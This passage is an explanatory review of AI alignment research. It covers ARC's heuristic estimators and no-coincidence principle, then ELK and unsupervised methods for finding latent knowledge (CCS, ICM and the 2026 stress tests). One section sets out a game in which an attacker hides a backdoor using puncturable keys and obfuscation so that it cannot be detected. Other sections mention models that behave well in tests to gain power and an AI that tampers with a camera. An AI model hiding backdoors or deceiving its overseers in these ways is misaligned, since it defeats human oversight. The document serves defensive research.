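The fact about b is true, but taking it into account moves the estimate away from the right answer. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1, but the sum is −1 if B and C are both −1. They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

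### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Among the whole numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so the same default assumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

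The same steps give the same answer for pairs x and x + 1, which is absurd because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about chance from the possibility that somebody will notice a connection the estimate missed. For primes x and x + 2, the estimate is about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and they would not be surprised to find none or several. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The probability covers only chance, not missed connections, so the method can assign a probability of 1 to a false statement.

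For twin primes, mathematicians know of several connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, because x itself is not a multiple of 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same calculation gives 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product 2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 is about 1.37, and including the larger primes reduces it to about 1.32, the increase of roughly 30 per cent reported in the 2022 paper.

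A heuristic estimate of the number of twin primes starts by assuming that x and x + 2 are each prime with probability about 1/ln x, independently of each other. Adding 1/(ln x)² over all x up to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. But the two events are not independent, because divisibility of x by a small prime affects whether x + 2 is divisible by it. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, giving about 8,250 pairs, and the true count is 8,169. No one has proved that some other dependence between x and x + 2 won't change the estimate for larger numbers.

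To see how widely the default applies, the researchers sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They judged their own arguments without formal rules and warned readers not to take the figure too seriously.

The default also works for computer programs. The program SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. If those bits behave like coin flips, a given input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, so the chance that at least one of them produces all zeros is about 63 per cent. Nobody could run enough inputs to check. ARC is interested in such estimates because a network's dangerous outputs may also be too rare to appear in a sample.

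### What an estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts the statement, rejects it or gives no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and always returns a number. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimate can only be as good as the arguments that somebody gives it. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

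1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. If somebody proves that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0.
4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
5. Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

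The paper states the fourth and sixth properties only informally because it does not define "irrelevant" or what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are connected.

Simple candidates fail quickly. One such estimator returns the midpoint between the tightest proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The tightest proven bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. The estimates of A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) are also 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2, even though the products themselves always add up to 1.

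In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their candidate for circuits takes into account the correlations its arguments point out, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. They also wanted an estimator that accepts a sound argument, such as the one about twin primes, and stays close to the right value even if somebody adds misleading arguments. An estimator could pass any fixed list of tests if its designer wrote the answers into it, so the researchers planned to keep a large private collection of test cases.

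### Errors that nobody can predict

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for another property that would narrow the choice. They start with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, the estimate is 90, an average of 4.5 for each digit. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

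Before the proof about √101 arrives, there should be no way to tell from the existing arguments whether it will raise or lower the estimate. If there were, the estimate should have moved already. The researchers call this the principle of unpredictable errors. Their simplest formula for it is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G is the estimator, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set. It means that the best guess about a later estimate is the current estimate. A stronger version requires the error of an estimate to be uncorrelated with other estimates that use the same arguments or fewer, since otherwise one could use those estimates to reduce the error.

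An estimator could satisfy the formula by recognising expressions of this form and copying the required answer, without giving sensible estimates for any others. The formula is also little help in finding an estimator, because even its simplest cases include the estimator's own code.

The researchers therefore tried a version without self-reference, in which errors must be unpredictable on average over a chosen collection of problems. If c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average zero, and 3c₂ is the estimate of 2c₁ + 3c₂, the error is 2c₁. This error averages zero and is unrelated to the estimate, but anyone who knows c₁ can predict it. Linear regression can combine several estimates so that the final error is uncorrelated with each of them, but it needs to know how the estimates are correlated.

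That calculation can be too hard even in a simple problem. The average product of several random variables that follow bell curves, and may be correlated, is a sum with one term for each way of pairing the variables. Four variables give three terms, and twenty give 654,729,075. An estimator can add up a large group of these terms efficiently if the group has a suitable structure. To merge two such partial sums by regression, it has to count the terms they share. The researchers proved that this counting is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. They conjectured that no other exact way of merging them is efficient either. A sampling method can merge the sums approximately, but may take extremely long when they overlap almost completely.

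Their other test was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The permanent cannot be negative if no entry is negative, but merging three natural estimates of it by regression gives a negative result for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s. Another merge, which follows from the presumption of independence, multiplies two of the estimates and divides by the third. It never gives a negative answer when no entry is negative, but its errors do not average to zero.

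Christiano and colleagues concluded that averaging over a collection of problems was unlikely to give the right definition, partly because the choice of collection is arbitrary. They also reported that, for logic circuits, an algorithm can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, though uninformative arguments change its estimates. They still thought a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but had no formal statement of this that satisfied them.

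### Scoring an explanation by its surprise

An estimator may also receive a one-sided argument. If Y is a sum of many terms and an argument calculates only the positive ones, the estimate could be much too high. The researchers were unsure whether the estimator should have to notice this, or whether a separate score should mark the argument as poor. One possible score is Hilton's surprise accounting, which charges an explanation for each calculation it contains:

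total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains after it.

A good explanation has a low total surprise, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Suppose that a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and that each answer has an even chance of being right by default. The bit counts for the two explanations in the last rows are invented.

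| Explanation | Its own cost | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Calculate every answer separately | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |
| A rule that makes each answer 90% likely to be right | 50 bits | 152 bits | 202 bits |
| A mechanism that makes every answer right | 120 bits | 0 bits | 120 bits |

Calculating every answer removes the surprise from the result but adds the same amount of surprise to the explanation. Christiano and colleagues point out that this score would not stop a one-sided argument from misleading the estimator. The score would help a search for good arguments, because a short explanation scores better than an exhaustive calculation.

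### Why a coincidence should have a reason

The search can succeed only if good explanations exist, and ARC's no-coincidence principle is the conjecture that they do. The 2024 paper credits the idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. In the version Matolcsi describes, every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation, in the right formal language, that is not much longer than the statement itself.

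Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a reversible circuit, which turns N bits into N bits and never gives the same output for two inputs. It therefore rearranges the 2ᴺ possible strings of bits. The number of possible rearrangements is (2ᴺ)!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 2ᴺ. If a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is 1/(2ᴺ)!, which is one in 40,320 for three bits and about one in 21 trillion for four.

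If a circuit leaves every string unchanged, the principle implies that something in its structure accounts for this. For instance, the second half of the circuit might undo the first half, gate by gate. Checking this takes about as many steps as there are gates, whereas testing every input of a 100-bit circuit would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. A list of all those results would also show that the circuit changes nothing, but the principle limits the length of the explanation, which excludes a list so much longer than a description of the circuit.

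*Heuristic explanations*, an overview of this line of research, lists a post by Eric Neyman on a computational form of the principle and a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

Matolcsi found the general principle dubious but not absurd. When ARC's researchers looked at famous theorems and conjectures, they could nearly always find a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. They disagreed about a few, including Jacobi's theorem on the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi more. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. ARC therefore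 has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that nobody has found its explanation yet.

An unexplained fact like this cannot refute the principle, since somebody may still find the explanation. Likewise, a failed heuristic argument cannot refute Winer's account, because he says that heuristic arguments can be wrong and that a more sophisticated one would explain the failure.

ARC doesn't yet know what form such an explanation should take for a neural network. Winer's best guess involves compression. For example, a short program could reproduce the large set of weights in AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That program would be slow, so the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a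 single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning.

### Backdoors and hidden structure

A network may have an explanation that nobody can recover from its finished weights. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility with a game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. The game goes as follows:

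1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, f\*, which gives the opposite answer at x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to tell which it is.

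The defender sees a complete description of the function. The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could begin with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The defender would then see the same kinds of function in both cases and could only guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. When this number, d, is large, the defender's best chance of winning is

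max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where Θ stands for a quantity proportional to d × ε within constant factors. The defender repeatedly learns a replacement function from a small sample of the function's behaviour and takes a majority vote on the answer for the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f\* differ. With d at 100 and ε at one in a million, the paper's proof gives an error rate of at most about 0.15 per cent. If ε is larger than 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs on which any pattern of answers is possible and reverse one answer, and nothing about the new pattern will look odd.

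Real defenders have limited time. If a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also defend that class efficiently, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the vote. The reverse is not always true, and defence can be much faster than learning. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to an answer. Suppose f and f\* each have at most 1,000 endpoints and differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. This requires the trigger's paths through the two trees to total at least 60 questions. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a path of 30 questions or more through f. The trigger's path through f\* is therefore almost certainly longer than 30 questions, and the defender can detect the backdoor by measuring that one path. This defence examines how the function reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection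 is supposed to do.

For circuits in general, an attacker can prevent any efficient defence if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a function that uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without it. The attacker must be able to "puncture" the key so that it works for every input but one. The second is an obfuscator, which rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several circuits with the same behaviour it came from.

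1. The attacker takes the keyed function, obfuscates it and calls the result f.
2. After learning the trigger, the attacker builds a circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the answer for the trigger separately.
3. If the stored answer is correct, this circuit behaves exactly like f, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart once the attacker has obfuscated both.
4. The attacker reverses the stored answer to get f\*. Without the full key, the correct answer looks like a coin flip, so an efficient defender cannot tell that it is now wrong.

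No defender with a realistic amount of time can do noticeably better than guessing, even though f\* differs from f on a single input. The proof assumes that both tools exist. Cryptographers have constructed obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, so many of them would accept this assumption. Whether the same holds for shallow circuits, which have few layers of gates, is still unknown.

The defender in this game has the complete circuit, the suspicious input and as many examples of ordinary behaviour as it has time to process. A method that only examines finished weights has no more than that, so it cannot detect every backdoor. The theorem assumes an attacker who deliberately hides the change, and does not show that ordinary training produces such networks. But under the worst-case standard of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a method must also work on a network that training has obfuscated.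 Winer of ARC says that the center therefore plans to watch training and record new structure as it enters the weights. This record could reveal structure that no one could find in the finished weights.

ARC would then need access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi asked what would happen if a company only continued training a base model it had built years earlier. He believed ARC's position was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

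### Deciding what to explain

A method that works alongside training has to divide its effort among an enormous number of facts, which Matolcsi described as a central unsolved problem in the first of the three posts that Hilton recommended. ARC's plan when he worked there was to define a score for explanations and improve an explanation while the model trained, using a limited share of the model's computing budget. The search would start with whatever was important and easy to explain. ARC hoped that the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception by the time the budget ran out.

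Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and nobody would want the search for explanations to reconstruct those events. But the search would have to break "the model behaves well in tests" into smaller facts, for example that the model wants power and that behaving well in tests helps it get power. Matolcsi saw no plan for a formal language that would accept the "Obama" continuation without explanation but still break down the good behaviour.

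A search for high-scoring explanations might also find ones that the model itself doesn't know. For example, a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity connects the two facts. By most standards an explanation that includes gravity is better, so the score would push the search toward rediscovering Newton's theory. Finding such explanations could take far more computation than training the model.

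Matolcsi reported that ARC had considered using a weaker, trusted model as a catastrophe detector to direct the search. Given enough time to think, this model might be able to recognise every dangerous action of a stronger model. It would be too slow to check every action in use, but the search could concentrate on why the stronger model so rarely triggers it. ARC had no method for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

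Other explanations depend on the outside world. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter, which runs code, explaining its success requires explaining why the interpreter works. People also explain many events by other people's aims. They expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. But the explanation "the vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" fits the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera. Matolcsi could not tell how much of this kind of explanation ARC meant to allow.

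One commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem, since reducing the loss determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from something more general. A good score for explanations might work the same way, allowing a fact to be treated as basic only where the model had learned it as basic. Matolcsi was not convinced, because training can produce a useful model without removing a hidden aim, whereas an explanation has to reveal that aim even if this neither improves the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler.

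In 2025 ARC was prepared to accept some logical facts without an explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano gave up this part of the position Matolcsi had criticised in 2026, agreeing that it was worrying. He said ARC would instead explain everything that follows from computation and learn only facts about the data. Under the new aim, ARC should be able to estimate from a network's workings how much losing the queen lowers its chance of winning against a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing out a number of games.

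He also said that ARC used to imagine finding a separate argument for each quantity, but now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation available and π is an explanation. A random network needs no explanation, and the estimate should improve as m grows. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly the same size that helps with any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of advice. The explanation can leave out unimportant details, because the estimator handles them by using more computation on the question. On this view, ARC no longer has to decide which facts about the model deserve an explanation.

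The choice remains for facts about the outside world. Christiano proposes learning everything about the environment needed to predict the model's loss, which he expects to cover whatever the model could have learned by reducing that loss. An explanation could then include the fact that a calculator gives correct results, without covering how the calculator works. He acknowledged that ARC had done less work on this part, and that the changes made the overall plan look much more ambitious.

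Christiano's reply makes it easier to tell whether the plan is failing. ARC must explain everything in a network that performs a well-defined computation with no data from the outside world. Matolcsi had already said that he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different tasks of this kind. Christiano expected that if ARC failed, it would probably fail on such networks too.

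## Experiments that look for a language model's knowledge without labels

While ARC worked on its theory of explanations, other researchers looked for hidden knowledge in existing language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) described a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The method uses neither the model's outputs nor labelled answers. Human labels cannot distinguish ELK's two reporters, so a method that needs no labels seemed to offer a way round the problem.

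### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Write each question as two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two form a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both statements and record its activations at the last word.
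3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" statements. This removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability that the statement is true.

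Training picks the probe's weights to make a loss as small as possible. If p₊ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" statement and p₋ the probability it gives to the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
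|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Both terms are necessary, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the first and one that always outputs 0 satisfies the second. To answer a question, the method averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, so if p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the probability that the answer is yes is 0.85.

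The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. Minimizing the loss can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the answers to the test questions and kept the better score, so their evaluation used one bit of information from labels. They pointed out that logic could supply this bit in principle. Two statements joined with "and", one from each group, must make a false statement, so the group that this conjunction falls into is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised.

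### The gain over asking directly

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with asking the model directly, adjusting the cut-off so that the model gave each of the two answers half the time. They also trained a probe on the correct labels as an upper limit. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

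| Model | Asked directly | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS improved accuracy by four percentage points on average, about a quarter of the improvement from a probe trained on labels. More than half of the average gain came from T5. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the question.

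In the experiment closest to ELK, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. A model trained to continue text may then keep answering wrongly even if it "knows" the right answers. Most of the models were not misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is evidence from one model that a probe can recover an answer the model has stopped giving.

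Burns saw this as empirical work related to ELK. He dropped the worst-case standard and hoped to exploit structure that real networks happen to have. He imagined a future model that forecasts news so well that it must know things no person knows. An unsupervised method treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't, so he thought its success on the first kind would be better evidence that it works on the second than the success of a method trained on human labels would be. He did not claim that CCS could separate what a model believes from what a person would say, and he guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a person would say.

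For stronger models, he proposed finding all the directions in the activations that behave like truth, of which he expected only a few, and then choosing among them. On a question too hard for any person, the direction for "what a person would say" should give a probability near one half, while the direction for the model's own belief should give one near zero or one. This test might work for an unsolved scientific question, but not for the SmartVault, whose owner would be confidently wrong about a faked video.

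A reader who was also working on ELK doubted that labels were the main issue. The reader argued that if a model represents truth as a single direction, reading that direction is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, so a probe trained on labels with a complexity penalty should find it too. On this view, supervised and unsupervised methods need nearly the same assumption, that truth has a simple representation, and the open question is whether this assumption holds for facts people don't understand. Burns put the chance that it does at 75 to 80 per cent, partly because he thought developers could change the training or the prompt to make it hold. The reader thought it more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human ability.

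### What the contrast pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Their paper also included a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores whether probabilities add up to one. Within a few months, Scott Emmons compared it with CCS to check how much the loss mattered. According to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Emmons found it 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS on the original results. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore came from the contrast pairs, so that accuracy is weak evidence for the argument about consistency.

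As another check, Roger (2023) tested probes with random weights in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. They averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because all of a probe's answers are flipped in the evaluation if it scores below half. One of the CCS researchers replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent still cuts errors by four-fifths.

Roger then trained twenty probes in sequence, each using a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over the series. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, removing the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. Because combinations of good directions are often good too, he concluded that picking out the model's belief would take at least 20 bits of information, rather than the handful Burns had hoped for. The CCS researcher thought the twenty probes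 might all be giving the same answers. Two well-separated clouds of points in a thousand-dimensional space can be divided by many different planes. Another of Roger's results fits that reading. When he removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, no probe did better than chance.

Roger's measurements of the loss are harder to reconcile with the original argument. The best constant answer is 0.4 for both statements, which gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this. They often rated "Yes" and "No" both true or both false, and still got the answer right because they usually rated the correct one as more likely to be true. So the probes had found something related to truth, but it did not behave like a probability. In their favour, a single probe trained on all the datasets did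 about as well as a separate probe for each.

The choice of questions also matters. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that in every original experiment half of the answers were yes and half no. If the right answer were always yes, every "Yes" statement would be true and every "No" statement false, so subtracting each group's average would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. Someone who did not know the answers would not know whether the set was balanced.

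### Features that are not knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other features. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe that assigns probability h to the "Yes" statement and 1 − h to the "No" statement has zero loss on every question, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero. The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of letters.

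A second theorem shows that any probe's answers to any chosen set of questions can be reversed without changing its loss. The reversal replaces both probabilities for each chosen question with one minus their value, so a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem uses a symmetrical version of the loss because the original favours low probabilities. (With the original formula, the swap would reduce the loss from 0.05 to 0.02.) The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that a probe restricted to one direction can express them or that training would find them, so the researchers turned to experiments.

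The first experiment tested each method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews. Half the prompts, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end, and the rest had "Shed". The unsupervised probes identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. PCA reliably sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. CCS gave mixed results. Its probes differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

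Real data rarely contains anything so crude, and in the next experiment the added text was an opinion. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everybody copies, and then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may simply have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect appeared only when Alice repeated her view several times.

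A third version left the opinion out of the final question. In a few example questions, Alice identified each text's topic correctly unless the text was about a company, when she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer on new texts about companies but did well on other texts. PCA and a clustering method mostly predicted the correct topic, so CCS was more easily misled here despite its principled loss.

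In all these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels worked well, so the activations still contained the answer. The unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent, and nothing in the loss makes that feature truth. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and had argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee finding truth. The ELK report had conjectured something similar about reporters.

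Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about how many truth-like features a large model has. Burns expected few, since a model gains little from constantly tracking what one particular person would think. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so more consistency rules would not exclude them. A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small, artificial case of the human simulator.

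Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Their method groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately. This removes a prominent distractor that shows up as a cluster, in the same way as "Yes" and "No", but the remaining feature may still be something other than truth.

### Labels that predict one another

The most successful unsupervised method since then does not use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a complete set of labels that a model finds coherent, and then train the model on them. Burns and Roger are among the authors. They call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM), and score a set of labels by

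α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P is the probability the pretrained model gives to a label after reading the rest as examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

They illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Only four of the 16 ways to label these claims true or false avoid contradiction. Two of those are mixed, for example favouring honesty but also hacking the tests, and their labels predict one another poorly. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and hacking. The model's understanding of "harmless" decides between them, a choice CCS could not make without a test label.

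Checking every possible set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradiction. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels |
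|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The labels in the last column are the correct answers, except in the third row, where they are the judgements of one person per example. Wen and colleagues found the results so close to those from training on the correct answers that they suspected the labels had leaked into the search. They repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. The comparison with CCS is uneven because ICM adjusts the language model, while CCS trains only a probe.

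They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. Another Anthropic model judged the results, so the comparison measures agreement with the company's existing standard.

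ICM can find only concepts the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing would lead a model to prefer such poems. Wen and colleagues still expect people to check that the model has understood instructions as intended.

### Stress tests in 2026

Success on standard datasets may depend on how tidy they are. For *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, built datasets with the untidiness they expected in real use. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting. In place of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous answers as a guide.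 They also tested probes trained on an easy task, statements about which of two numbers is larger, and applied to the hard one. The ELK report starts with this strategy and rejects it.

The first experiments tested the effect of distractors. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. In a set of political statements, the speaker's politics were a distractor that nobody had planted. The researchers asked for factual accuracy, but every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts.

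Next they varied the balance of the training set, using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the probe trained on comparing numbers, which reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. A developer trying to detect rare sabotage would have this kind of training set. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as before or better when every one was wrong, which the researchers had not expected.

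Their last test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about both. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised training with the easy task, helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

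*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper from the previous month, proposes an explanation for why methods like ICM work. It treats ICM, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways to find the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model, and argues that this is the best available guard against overfitting a small number of labels. The argument depends on the pretrained model closely approximating the process that produced its training data. This is a reason for caution in ELK, because people wrote most of that data, and the most probable set of answers may be the one that people would give.

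*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) returns to using labels. It describes ELK's two reporters, then trains a model with feedback of varying quality, telling the model each time how good the oversight is. The trained model is then asked to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The method would fail in the way the ELK report describes if the model learned to satisfy the best evaluator it met in training and did the same when asked to imagine an ideal one.

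### The cases these tests leave out

These experiments can show whether a model holds correct answers that it doesn't give when asked, and whether a procedure can recover them without labels. But on most of the datasets, a well-informed person would also give the true answer. Even on questions about common misconceptions, a reporter that imitated a careful scholar would answer every question correctly, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the reporter is the direct translator or a good human simulator.

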